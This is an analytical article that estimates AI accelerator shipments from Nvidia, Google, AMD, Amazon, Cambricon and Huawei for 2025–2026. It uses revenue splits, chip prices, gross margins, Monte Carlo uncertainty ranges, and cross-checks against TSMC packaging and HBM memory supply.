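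There is less evidence for the price of Blackwell Ultra. HSBC estimated that a rack would cost $3 million, about 15% more than its estimate for the first version. Apple reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million per rack, or $51,000 to $55,000 per chip, but it buys far fewer chips than a hyperscaler. The upgrade adds about 100 gigabytes of memory per chip, which would raise the price by $6,000 if memory costs $15 per gigabyte and Nvidia earns a 75% margin on it. Epoch AI used this evidence to estimate a price of $38,000 to $49,000 per chip.

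Its data end in October 2025, and component costs have risen since. Nvidia's gross margin was still 74.9% a year later, which suggests the company had passed much of the increase on to customers. The example therefore extends the top of the range to $53,000 and uses $45,000 as the middle value.

Nvidia gave neither a shipment count nor an average system price for Vera Rubin, according to *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026). An earlier price increase offers a rough guide. The midpoint of Epoch AI's price range for the first Blackwell racks is about 45% above the midpoint of its 2025 range for Hopper. A similar increase over Blackwell Ultra's $45,000 would put Rubin at about $65,000. A single earlier increase is weak evidence for the next one, so the example allows for any price from $48,000 to $88,000.

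Nvidia's prices may soon change again. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028, which begins in early 2027. Nvidia also expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% in the last quarter of fiscal 2027. At a margin of 71.5%, a chip sells for 3.5 times its production cost, compared with four times at 75%. An analyst who kept using 75% to estimate prices from costs would overestimate prices by about 14% and count too few chips.

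### The quarter to October 2026

The first two deductions leave about $82 billion of hardware revenue:

$107.6 billion × 0.79 × 0.97 = $82 billion

The example converts chips into H100 equivalents using peak 8-bit speeds of about 5,000 trillion operations per second for Blackwell Ultra and 17,500 trillion for Rubin. Dividing these by the H100's 1,979 trillion gives factors of about 2.5 and 8.8. Both speeds are for chips in racks, which in the Blackwell generation are rated 10% higher than chips sold separately.

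| Step | Blackwell Ultra | Vera Rubin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hardware revenue | 79% | 21% | 100% |
| Hardware revenue | $65.1 billion | $17.3 billion | $82 billion |
| Average selling price | $45,000 | $65,000 | |
| Number of chips | 1.45 million | 0.27 million | 1.7 million |
| H100e per chip | 2.5 | 8.8 | |
| H100 equivalents | 3.7 million | 2.4 million | 6.0 million |

Rubin made up about 16% of the chips but 39% of the computing capacity. Its roughly 270,000 chips would fill about 3,700 racks. If Rubin's conversion factor were 7.8 H100e per chip instead of 8.8, the total would fall by about 270,000 H100e.

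With Epoch AI's 2025 prices, the formula gives about 1.05 million chips, or 2.5 million H100e, for the October 2025 quarter. Over the following year, data-center revenue rose by a factor of 2.1, the number of chips by 1.6 and computing capacity by 2.4. The growth in capacity is close to the 2.5-fold annual growth that Epoch AI has found since 2024, but this is only a partial check because both estimates rely on similar prices.

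These are chips sold, and some would not have been running by the end of October, because Nvidia records revenue before customers install the equipment.

### From a single estimate to a range

Four of the five uncertain inputs don't change the result much when an analyst moves each one across its range and holds the others at their middle values.

| Input | Range | Chips (millions) | H100e (millions) |
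|---|---|---|---|
| Computing's share of data-center revenue | 75–83% | 1.63–1.80 | 5.7–6.3 |
| Hardware's share of computing revenue | 95–99% | 1.68–1.75 | 5.9–6.1 |
| Rubin's share of hardware revenue | 18–24% | 1.70–1.73 | 5.8–6.2 |
| Blackwell Ultra's price | $38,000–$53,000 | 1.50–1.98 | 5.5–6.7 |
| Vera Rubin's price | $48,000–$88,000 | 1.64–1.81 | 5.4–6.8 |

The estimated number of chips is sensitive mainly to uncertainty in the price of Blackwell Ultra, which alone can move the count by about 15% either way. The estimate of computing capacity depends on the prices of both Blackwell Ultra and Rubin, and slightly more on Rubin's. Rubin brought in only about a fifth of the revenue, but its price is less certain, and each Rubin chip counts as almost nine H100s.

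Setting every input to its least favourable value gives 4.4 million H100e, and the most favourable values give 8.4 million. That range is too wide to be a 90% interval, because five independent guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Analysts instead use the Monte Carlo method, which Epoch AI describes in its model of AMD's sales. A computer picks a random value for each input from its range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The median result is the central estimate, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

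Two possible draws show how this works:

| Input | First draw | Second draw |
|---|---|---|
| Computing's share | 77% | 81% |
| Hardware's share | 96% | 98% |
| Rubin's share | 20% | 23% |
| Blackwell Ultra's price | $48,000 | $42,000 |
| Vera Rubin's price | $60,000 | $55,000 |
| Result | 5.7 million H100e | 7.1 million H100e |

For a simple formula like this one, an analyst can approximate the interval by hand. Each input's effect in the earlier table has a half-width, such as 0.7 million H100e for Rubin's price and 0.6 million for Blackwell Ultra's. Squaring the five half-widths, adding them and taking the square root gives about 1 million H100e, so the 90% interval is roughly 5 million to 7 million H100e. The same calculation for the number of chips gives about 1.4 million to 2 million.

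This assumes that the errors are independent, which is doubtful for the two prices. If more expensive memory has raised the price of Blackwell Ultra by more than the example allows, it has probably done the same to the price of Rubin. If the two prices always moved together, the interval would widen to about 4.8 million to 7.6 million H100e. If Nvidia published both average prices, the interval would shrink to about 5.6 million to 6.4 million.

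The accuracy of the sampling also depends on the ranges an analyst chooses, which are partly a matter of judgement. Epoch AI calls its own range for the first Blackwell racks a "somewhat unprincipled widening" of a narrower range. Epoch AI's published intervals are typically wider than the one in this example, which treats the chips' speeds as exact and ignores older models still on sale.

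## Counting chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Chinese makers

Other chip makers' figures are harder to use than Nvidia's. AMD combines AI chips with ordinary processors in its reported sales, Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centers, and China's Huawei is not publicly traded. Analysts count these companies' chips using suppliers' accounts, managers' remarks, evidence from data centers or other analysts' counts.

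### Google's TPU

Broadcom's AI revenue includes Google's payments for TPUs and sales of networking equipment and custom chips for other companies. Broadcom's managers have said that custom chips, including TPUs, make up roughly 65% to 70% of the total. AI revenue was $12.2 billion in fiscal 2024, so custom chips brought in about $8 billion to $8.5 billion.

Epoch AI estimated Google's part by subtracting payments from Meta, Broadcom's other main custom-chip customer that year. Meta disclosed these payments, about $987 million, because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on its board. That left $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. For 2025, Epoch AI estimated Google's part at about $12 billion out of $13 billion, based on the growth in Google's capital spending and analysts' estimates of its share.

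Google doesn't publish the price it pays, so Epoch AI builds one from the cost of production. It adds up the silicon die, the high-bandwidth memory, TSMC's advanced packaging, and the circuit board, power delivery, assembly and testing. It then adds Broadcom's gross margin:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500 at a 60% margin. The table shows how many such chips $1 billion would buy at different margins.

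| Broadcom's margin | Price | Chips per $1 billion | Difference from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2,000 | 500,000 | +25% |
| 60% | $2,500 | 400,000 | – |
| 65% | $2,857 | 350,000 | −12.5% |
| 75% | $4,000 | 250,000 | −37.5% |

Epoch AI uses a margin of about 60% for Broadcom's custom chips, with a plausible range of 50% to 65%. In early 2024, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said custom chips could earn margins similar to the whole company's, then around 75%. In 2025, Broadcom said repeatedly that they earned less than that, and the bank UBS estimated 55%. Tan later rejected a suggestion of 45% to 50%.

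Broadcom's more recent accounts allow a rough check. In the quarter that ended in early August 2026, its semiconductor division had an operating margin of 61% and operating expenses of 6% of revenue, which imply a gross margin of 67%. (The 76% gross margin given in Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the earnings call, is probably an error.) Custom chips made up about 59% of the division's revenue. If its other products had a gross margin of 70% to 80%, custom chips had one between 58% and 65%.

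The mix of TPU versions affects the estimated chip count even more than the margin does. Epoch AI puts the price at about $4,100 for the v6e and $12,000 for the v7 (Ironwood), so a billion dollars buys about 244,000 v6e chips or 83,000 v7 chips. Production tends to switch quickly from one version to the next, and Epoch AI's estimates of the mix rely heavily on conversations with industry experts.

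### Broadcom's latest quarter

Broadcom's AI revenue reached $16.7 billion in the August quarter, and custom chips made up 73% of it, or $12.2 billion. An analyst who still assumed a 65% share would undercount chip revenue by $1.3 billion.

Broadcom now has six custom-chip customers, so subtracting Meta's payments is no longer enough. HSBC had estimated that Google would account for 78% of custom-chip revenue in 2026. Assuming that 80% of the quarter's revenue came from TPUs, and that all of them were v7s:

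$12.2 billion × 0.80 ÷ $12,000 = about 810,000 TPUs

At 2.3 H100 equivalents each, these TPUs equal 1.9 million H100 equivalents. If the $12,000 price reflects a 60% margin, the count would be about 1 million TPUs at a 50% margin and 710,000 at a 65% margin. One research firm put the v7's price at $8,000, which would raise the count to 1.2 million TPUs.

The true number may well be lower than 810,000. Broadcom said that its custom chips contain more and more memory, which raises their cost. It had also begun shipping the next version, the 8i, which has more memory than the v7. A year earlier, according to Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, Broadcom had reported more than $10 billion of orders for whole racks from a new customer, and revenue from racks pays for other parts as well as chips.

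Tan said custom-chip "shipments" were up more than 3.5 times on the year, but he was probably measuring them in dollars rather than units. Total AI revenue had grown 3.2-fold while the custom-chip share rose from 65% to 73%, so custom-chip revenue had grown about 3.6-fold. If v7s replaced many of the cheaper v6es, the number of chips grew much less.

### TPUs sold to other companies

Google used to be the only direct buyer of TPUs, and other companies rented them through its cloud. In 2026, Broadcom delivered large numbers of TPU v7s to Anthropic as well as Google. Anthropic's chips belong in a count of all TPUs but not in a count of Google's purchases.

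Google also sells TPU systems for customers to install in their own data centers, and offers them through other providers such as Oracle. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that these sales were "a meaningful contributor" to Google Cloud's growth in the third quarter of 2026. The price of a system covers software, optical networking and other hardware as well as chips, so dividing Google's revenue from these systems by the $12,000 that Broadcom charges for a chip would not give the number of chips sold. Google has not published that number.

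Broadcom's revenue will also exclude some TPUs, because the Taiwanese designer MediaTek is working with Google on another version, the 8t. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Tan said Broadcom was shipping the 8i ahead of the 8t. The number of missing TPUs was therefore probably small in the summer of 2026, but it will grow once MediaTek ships in volume.

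### AMD

AMD's data-center revenue combines its Instinct AI chips with its EPYC server processors. Two disclosures help to separate them for 2024. Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion for the year, and quarterly revenue from the MI300 series first passed $1 billion in the second quarter. Epoch AI fitted a steady increase around these figures, estimating $0.7 billion, $1 billion, $1.5 billion and $1.8 billion for the four quarters. The annual total is fairly secure, but three of the quarterly figures are assumptions or interpolations.

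Reported prices for AMD's main 2024 chip, the MI300X, ranged from about $10,000 for Microsoft to $15,000. At those prices, $5 billion buys 330,000 to 500,000 chips. The actual mix of chips included some cheaper models, such as the 44,500 MI300A chips made for the El Capitan supercomputer, which cost an estimated $6,000 to $7,500 each.

Separating the two products became harder in 2025. US export controls stopped sales of a version for China, and demand for the MI325X was weak. Epoch AI estimates that Instinct's share of data-center revenue fell from about half in late 2024 to about 30% in the second quarter of 2025. The share recovered when the MI350 series was released. For the third quarter, Epoch AI's estimates of Instinct revenue range from $1.5 billion to $2.4 billion, out of total data-center revenue of $4.34 billion.

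Growth rates can then set an upper limit on Instinct revenue in the third quarter of 2026. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that AMD's data-center revenue rose 97% to $8.5 billion that quarter, while server sales to both cloud companies and other businesses more than doubled. If all data-center revenue except Instinct came from EPYC processors, EPYC brought in $1.9 billion to $2.8 billion a year earlier and at least twice as much in 2026. That leaves at most $2.8 billion to $4.6 billion for Instinct, depending on the year-earlier EPYC estimate.

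AMD had also begun shipping its MI455X in volume, and the chip's price is unknown too. At $25,000 per chip, the bottom of Epoch AI's price range for the older MI355X, the limit would be 110,000 to 180,000 chips. A higher price would lower the limit.

The same reasoning is less useful for the previous quarter. AMD (2026) reported that data-center revenue had more than doubled, but some of that growth was a recovery from a year earlier, when export controls had held down Instinct sales.

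### Cambricon

Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer listed in Shanghai, publishes the number of chips it makes and sells. Its 2025 annual report gives 127,673 units produced and 117,436 sold, but these totals include small "edge" chips for devices outside data centers. Epoch AI removes them to find sales of the Siyuan 590, which accounts for nearly all of Cambricon's AI chip revenue.

The report says production grew 409.84% in 2025, to 127,673 units, so 2024 production was 127,673 ÷ 5.0984, or about 25,042 units. Sales grew 201.57%, which puts 2024 sales at about 38,943 units. Epoch AI assumes that all the units produced in 2024 were Siyuan 590s and that the other 13,901 units sold were edge chips. Edge revenue was 6.54 million yuan in 2024, or about 471 yuan per chip. In 2025 it was 3.39 million yuan, or about 7,204 chips at the same price.

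| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold, all products | 38,943 | 117,436 |
| Edge chips | 13,901 | 7,204 |
| Siyuan 590 chips | 25,042 | 110,232 |
| Revenue from data-center products | 1.17 billion yuan | 6.48 billion yuan |
| Revenue per Siyuan 590 | about 46,600 yuan ($6,400) | about 58,800 yuan ($8,500) |

The weakest step is treating all of Cambricon's 2024 production as Siyuan 590s, because the production figure covers every product. But other estimates for that year are 25,000 to 26,000 chips. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly bought about 20,000, or 80%, which is close to the 79% of revenue that came from Cambricon's largest customer. An error would also have little effect on the 2025 count, which would rise by less than 7% even if Cambricon had sold no edge chips that year.

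The price is less certain than the count because the revenue includes some complete servers. The chip's speed is also uncertain. Epoch AI uses 0.26 H100e per chip, which makes Cambricon's 2025 sales equal to about 29,000 H100e. That is less than 0.5% of the Nvidia estimate for the October 2026 quarter.

### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rents out its Trainium chips, so customers pay for the time they use them. In February 2026, Amazon reported annualised revenue of more than $10 billion from Trainium and its ordinary Graviton processors combined. By the summer, its chips business had passed $25 billion, according to Amazon's *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year*. Dividing either figure by a chip price would not give the number of chips, because the same chip can be rented out year after year.

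The best evidence is a single remark in Amazon's February results that it had "landed" 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. On the earnings call, Amazon said "over 1.4 million". "Landed" could mean delivered or already running, and the figure seems to describe early February, not the end of December. Epoch AI still uses 1.4 million for the end of 2025 and suggests an error of perhaps 10%.

Before that disclosure, Epoch AI had worked upwards from data centers, and its first count proved too high. Using satellite data and Amazon's statements, it estimated that two sites built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, held about 1.03 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. It assumed that they accounted for 70% to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips, and that Anthropic used 60% to 90% of all of them. With the middle of each range, the total is:

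1.03 million ÷ 0.775 ÷ 0.75 = about 1.8 million chips

Epoch AI's full model gave an estimate of 1.9 million chips, with a 90% interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. The number of chips at the two sites is a useful minimum for the total. The total depends heavily on Anthropic's share, which Epoch AI calls a rough guess.

Later remarks are harder to use. In his 2026 letter, published by Amazon, chief executive Andy Jassy wrote that Trainium3 had started shipping at the beginning of the year and was nearly fully subscribed. Customers had therefore reserved most of the supply, but he did not say how large it was. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Jassy said in October that AWS was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds. That works out at about 6,200 a day, or 570,000 a quarter. Jassy did not say how many of these were Nvidia chips, which AWS also installs. The 570,000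 chips would add up to about 380,000 H100e if all were Trainium2s, or 1.4 million if all were Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra.

### Huawei's Ascend

For Huawei's Ascend chips, Epoch AI combines other analysts' counts. For 2024 most of them agree on 400,000 to 450,000 of the 910B model, though the *Financial Times* reported only 200,000. For 2025 they disagree about both the total and the mix:

| Source | 910B | 910C | Total |
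|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Bernstein, a research firm | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| US Commerce Department | – | – | 200,000 |
| Epoch AI's synthesis | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 |

The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, which would exclude any that used the processor dies Huawei obtained from TSMC or the memory it imported. Epoch AI gives SemiAnalysis more weight because SemiAnalysis publishes far more detail, while the other estimates mostly appear in press reports as numbers without supporting detail.

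The newer 910C is more than twice as fast as the 910B, so total computing capacity depends heavily on the mix of the two. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's speed ranges, SemiAnalysis's count is equivalent to about 560,000 H100e and Bernstein's to about 390,000. Bernstein's count has 13% fewer chips but 30% less computing capacity. Epoch AI's own estimate is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval excludes Bernstein's figure, so it is probably too narrow for anyone less confident in SemiAnalysis than Epoch AI is.

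### Which counts to trust

Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia estimates and describes its Trainium estimates as the weakest, citing indirect evidence and limited analyst coverage. Trainium2 is an exception because Amazon disclosed a count, which is better than any indirect estimate. The ranking below orders estimates of the number of chips, not their computing capacity, from most to least reliable.

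| Rank | Method | Chips | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company's own count | Cambricon in 2025; Trainium2 up to early 2026 | Other products in the total; unclear dates and wording |
| 2 | Separate revenue ÷ reported price | Nvidia | Price |
| 3 | Supplier's revenue ÷ price built from costs | Google's TPU | Mix of versions; margin |
| 4 | Estimated share of combined revenue ÷ reported price | AMD's Instinct | Split between AI chips and processors |
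| 5 | Other analysts' counts | Huawei's Ascend | Unpublished methods |
| 6 | Remarks about demand or installation | Trainium3 | No count to start from |

TPUs could become harder to count than AMD's chips as Broadcom gains customers and MediaTek begins to supply Google. Trainium may become easier to count. According to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), Jassy said in October that Amazon intends to offer it outside AWS at the end of 2027. Direct sales would give analysts a price to work with.

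## Checking chip counts against packaging and memory supply

Analysts can use the supply of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to check a chip count estimated from revenue. Dividing the supply of either by the amount each chip needs gives a second count that doesn't depend on chip prices. For Nvidia's October 2026 quarter, packaging capacity appears to have been enough for about 2.8 million chips, compared with the 1.7 million estimated from revenue. Errors in chip prices alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

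### Why packaging and memory limited production

In its CoWoS process, TSMC mounts processor dies cut from silicon wafers next to stacks of memory on a wafer-sized layer of fine wiring, then cuts that layer into packages. Nvidia's Rubin, for example, joins two large processor dies to eight memory stacks of 12 chips each, according to a press report quoted by Parekh. Failures at this stage are expensive because they waste the processor dies and the memory as well.

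Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, but only about 10% of its advanced processor wafers. Phone and computer makers used many of the other wafers. The AI chip designers could in principle have bought more wafers, but they would have had trouble packaging the extra dies or getting memory for them. Epoch AI therefore concluded that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production that year.

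The four designers used 98% to 99% of CoWoS packaging capacity in late 2024 and early 2025, but only 83% to 86% in the rest of 2025, after TSMC expanded it. Their share of HBM rose from about two thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025, partly because newer chips carry much more of it. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes, while Blackwell Ultra has 288.

By late 2026, processor wafers were scarce too. In January, TSMC had already called its own wafer supply the main bottleneck for AI, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported shortages of packaging and of both of TSMC's most advanced manufacturing processes. A month later, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the gap between supply and demand was still large and he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, according to Yicai.

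Newer AI chips use TSMC's 3-nanometer process, so their designers compete with phone makers for wafers. In 2025, Apple alone probably used more of these wafers than all four AI chip designers. TSMC has expanded production quickly. It took in $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and 3-nanometer chips made up 33% of its wafer revenue. If wafers accounted for 85% of total revenue and 3-nanometer wafers cost $20,000 each, TSMC sold about 655,000 of them, up from Epoch AI's estimate of 400,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Demand still exceeded supply, although Dean had written in *Compute Forecast* (2025) that wafers were "very unlikely" to limit AI chip production for three years.

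### TSMC's statements and analysts' estimates

TSMC publishes its revenue and spending but not its packaging capacity. In October it expected 2026 revenue to grow by 44% in dollars and kept its capital budget at $60 billion to $64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). On its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC allocated 10% to 20% of that budget to packaging, testing, mask making and other items. That is about $6 billion to $13 billion for all of these together, a range too wide to convert into packaging lines. In July, Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight", according to Wang's *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (2026).

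Estimates of how many wafers TSMC can package each month come from analysts and the trade press. Epoch AI uses 65,000 to 75,000 for the end of 2025 and 90,000 to 110,000 for the end of 2026. More recent estimates for 2026 are higher. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 130,000 for the end of the year, and TechNews reported that the bank Mizuho raised its 2026 estimate from 120,000 to 140,000.

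TSMC's own statements allow a rough check. Packaging made up slightly more than 10% of its revenue in 2025, and in January the company expected a share in the low teens for 2026. If the share rises from 10.5% to between 11% and 14% while total revenue grows by 44%, packaging revenue will grow by about 50% to 90%. Average CoWoS capacity would grow by 58% if TSMC reached 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, by 86% at 130,000 and by 95% at 140,000. Mizuho's figure of 140,000 therefore looks slightly high, while the other two both fall within the range. Higher packaging prices would favor 100,000, because less of the revenue growth would then come from added capacity. TSMC was considering a 20% price increase, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

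Analysts also have to estimate how much of the capacity each customer uses. Epoch AI converted its revenue-based chip counts into wafers and found that Nvidia used about 377,000 in 2025, or 59% of supply. For 2024 it estimated 187,000, close to the bank JP Morgan's estimate of 192,000. The two differ more on Google's TPU in 2025. Epoch AI estimated 81,000 wafers and JP Morgan estimated 96,000, but JP Morgan's figure covers all of Broadcom and may include chips for Meta. JP Morgan does not publish its method, so it is hard to know how independent the two sets of estimates are.

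### From wafers to chips

The calculation for one customer is:

number of chips = wafers per month × months × customer's share × packages per wafer × yield

The yield is the share of packages that work. Epoch AI finds how many packages fit on a wafer by laying out the processor dies and memory stacks and measuring the area they cover.

Blackwell Ultra has two dies, each close to the largest size that chipmaking machines can print at once, about 26 by 33 millimeters. With a column of four memory stacks on either side, each 11 millimeters wide, the package measures roughly 52 by 55 millimeters. A wafer is 300 millimeters across and loses about 3 millimeters around the edge. A straight grid holds 16 packages, in rows of two, four, four, four and two. Dividing the wafer's usable area by the package's area would give almost 24, because it ignores the space lost around the curved edge.

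Chips are packaged about eight weeks before they are sold, so most of those sold in Nvidia's October quarter were packaged between June and August. The table assumes that capacity rose steadily during the year, from 70,000 wafers a month to 100,000 by December in the low case, 130,000 in the middle case and 140,000 in the high case.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers per month, June to August 2026 | 86,000 | 102,000 | 108,000 |
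| Wafers over three months | 258,000 | 306,000 | 324,000 |
| Nvidia's share | 50% | 59% | 65% |
| Packages per wafer | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Yield | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| Number of chips | 1.7 million | 2.8 million | 3.3 million |

The middle yield comes from *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) and has little effect on the result. Nvidia's share matters more, and the 59% figure is a year old. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia's share to fall in 2027 as AMD packages more processors for AI agents. If that shift has already begun, the middle case is too high.

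The calculation also treats every package as a Blackwell Ultra. Rubin packages may be larger, in which case fewer fit on a wafer. Other Nvidia products may use some of the packaging capacity, and TSMC may not have used all of it.

The two methods agree better on growth than on the number of chips. With the same assumptions, packaging capacity was enough for about 1.5 million chips in the October 2025 quarter, compared with 1.05 million estimated from revenue. Over the following year, the packaging estimate grew 1.9-fold and the revenue estimate 1.6-fold. Packaging gave the higher figure in both years, which suggests that at least one of its inputs is consistently too generous.

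### From memory to chips

If memory makers published the number of HBM stacks they shipped, an analyst could divide it by the number in each chip. At eight stacks per chip, 8 million stacks are enough for 1 million chips. The same method works with gigabytes:

number of chips = gigabytes of HBM × customer's share × packaging yield ÷ gigabytes per chip

Memory makers do not consistently publish even their HBM revenue, so Epoch AI estimates the market's total revenue from partial disclosures. Micron, for instance, reported nearly $2 billion of HBM revenue for the quarter that ended in August 2025. If Micron had a fifth of the market, the whole market was worth about $10 billion that quarter. Epoch AI estimates $9.5 billion for July to September and $11.2 billion for October to December.

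If Nvidia bought 69% of the memory in that last quarter, its share for 2025 as a whole, at $15 per gigabyte, it would have received about 515 million gigabytes. At a 98% yield, that is enough for about 1.75 million chips with 288 gigabytes each. Even if memory supply had not grown since late 2025, it would therefore have covered the 1.7 million chips estimated from revenue for the October 2026 quarter.

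This estimate depends on the price of memory but not on Nvidia's prices. At $10 per gigabyte, the same money buys enough memory for 2.6 million chips, and at $20 only enough for 1.3 million. The estimate also includes memory that Nvidia bought to keep in stock.

The amount of memory in each AI chip can also change. SK Hynix said in October that some customers were moving from stacks of 12 memory chips to stacks of eight to build more AI chips from a limited supply, according to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. A million Rubins with 12-chip stacks need 96 million memory chips, which would be enough for 1.5 million Rubins with eight-chip stacks. An analyst who still assumed 12-chip stacks would therefore count a third too few AI chips. SK Hynix expects the new memory chips to hold more data, which would make up for much of the capacity lost in the smaller stacks.

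### Sold-out supply and rising prices

SK Hynix said its DRAM, the type of memory that includes HBM, was effectively sold out through 2029, and that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. Its signed long-term contracts with 14 customers cover only a little over half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. The rest of the claim relies on purchases still under negotiation. The contracts are better evidence of future sales than customers' requests because they set price ranges and require deposits, while customers facing a shortage may ask for more than they expect to receive.

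Samsung has sold all the HBM it plans to supply in 2027 at its target prices and expects the memory shortage to continue into 2028, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판*. Micron had also sold out its HBM for 2025. These statements are good evidence that memory makers can sell everything they produce, but they do not show how much they produce, since a company can sell out even when its production is flat.

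SK Hynix's latest results show how easily a price rise can be mistaken for a rise in volume. Nam (2026) reported in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* that the company's revenue more than quadrupled in a year. The table's 2025 figures are calculated from the growth rates, and its operating costs are revenue minus profit.

| Trillion won | July to September 2025 | July to September 2026 | Change |
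|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 24.4 | 104.6 | +328% |
| Operating profit | 11.4 | 83.3 | +632% |
| Operating costs | 13.1 | 21.3 | +63% |

If shipments had grown as fast as revenue, the cost per unit would have fallen by 62%, which is unlikely given that SK Hynix says advanced memory is becoming harder to make. If shipments grew in line with costs, the average price rose about 2.6-fold, and treating all the revenue growth as volume would overestimate memory shipments by the same factor. The figures cover all of the company's memory, so they do not give the price increase for HBM.

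HBM prices are set in separate contracts. According to 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영*, SK Hynix has agreed prices and volumes for 2027 that reflect the higher value of its newest generation, HBM4, and expects the profitability gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM to narrow. HBM revenue could therefore rise in 2027 partly because each stack costs more.

A change of memory generation can mislead in a similar way. Samsung's HBM4 revenue more than tripled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 60% of its HBM revenue. If total HBM revenue in the third quarter is set at 100, HBM4 revenue rose from at most 20 to 60. If revenue from older generations stayed at 40, the total rose from about 60 to 100, or by about two thirds. It rose by less if HBM4 replaced some older memory.

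Market shares can shift at the same time. The research firm Bernstein estimated that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in HBM revenue that quarter (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판*). An analyst who divided SK Hynix's revenue by its old, larger share would underestimate the market.

### How far ahead suppliers' figures look

Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes a processor wafer about 10 weeks before the completed chip is sold, with a range of eight to 14 weeks. For memory it assumes eight weeks, with a range of eight to 16. The table adds an assumed delay of up to a month for companies such as Dell to build the chips into servers, though Nvidia's own racks may not need it.

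| Signal | Approximate lead over finished servers |
|---|---|
| Chips enter packaging | 1.5 to 3.5 months |
| TSMC finishes processor wafers | 2 to 4 months |
| Memory makers supply HBM | 2 to 5 months |
| Memory makers agree the next year's HBM sales in October | 4 to 19 months |
| TSMC orders packaging equipment | 9 to 12 months or more |
| TSMC decides to build another 3-nanometer factory | 17 to 24 months or more |

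The equipment figure starts from the delivery time of at least seven to nine months given in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). The factory figure is based on a Tainan plant that TSMC announced in October 2026 for production in the first half of 2028, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript of the company's call.

Publication delays shorten this lead. TSMC is one of the fastest sources because it reports revenue monthly, about ten days after the month ends. On 10 September, TSMC (2026) reported that August revenue was 53.3% higher than a year earlier. Many of the AI chips made from August's wafers would have gone on sale around late October, about six weeks after the announcement. But monthly revenue also includes phone and car chips, so it is a better early sign of changes in overall demand than of the number of AI chips.

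### When the two counts disagree

An analyst should first check that both counts cover the same chips. Comparing chips sold with packaging capacity in the same quarter makes supply look too large when capacity is growing.

If supply is still too small for the revenue-based count, the count may be too high, perhaps because the analyst assumed too low a price or included networking revenue. The packaging estimate could also be too low. Other companies are expanding their packaging lines to take work that TSMC cannot handle, so TSMC's capacity is no longer a strict upper limit. In Epoch AI's model, estimated CoWoS use in early 2025 was so close to estimated supply that it exceeded supply in many simulations. Epoch AI is cautious about that quarter's result and trusts the annual totals more.

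Supply can also exceed sales because some chips remain unsold. In 2025, US export controls left Nvidia with an estimated 600,000 to 700,000 finished H20s that it could not sell to China. It also reportedly held about 700,000 H200s at the end of that year. These chips had used packaging and memory without bringing in revenue, so the supply-based count better estimated how many chips Nvidia had made, and the revenue-based count how many it had sold.

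If Nvidia had sold all 2.8 million chips that its suppliers might have been able to package for the October 2026 quarter, its estimated hardware revenue of $82 billion would average about $29,000 per chip. That is below the low end of Epoch AI's price range for the first version of Blackwell, $33,000, so the revenue-based count of 1.7 million remains the better estimate of sales. Averaging the two counts would mix chips sold with chips that suppliers might have been able to package.

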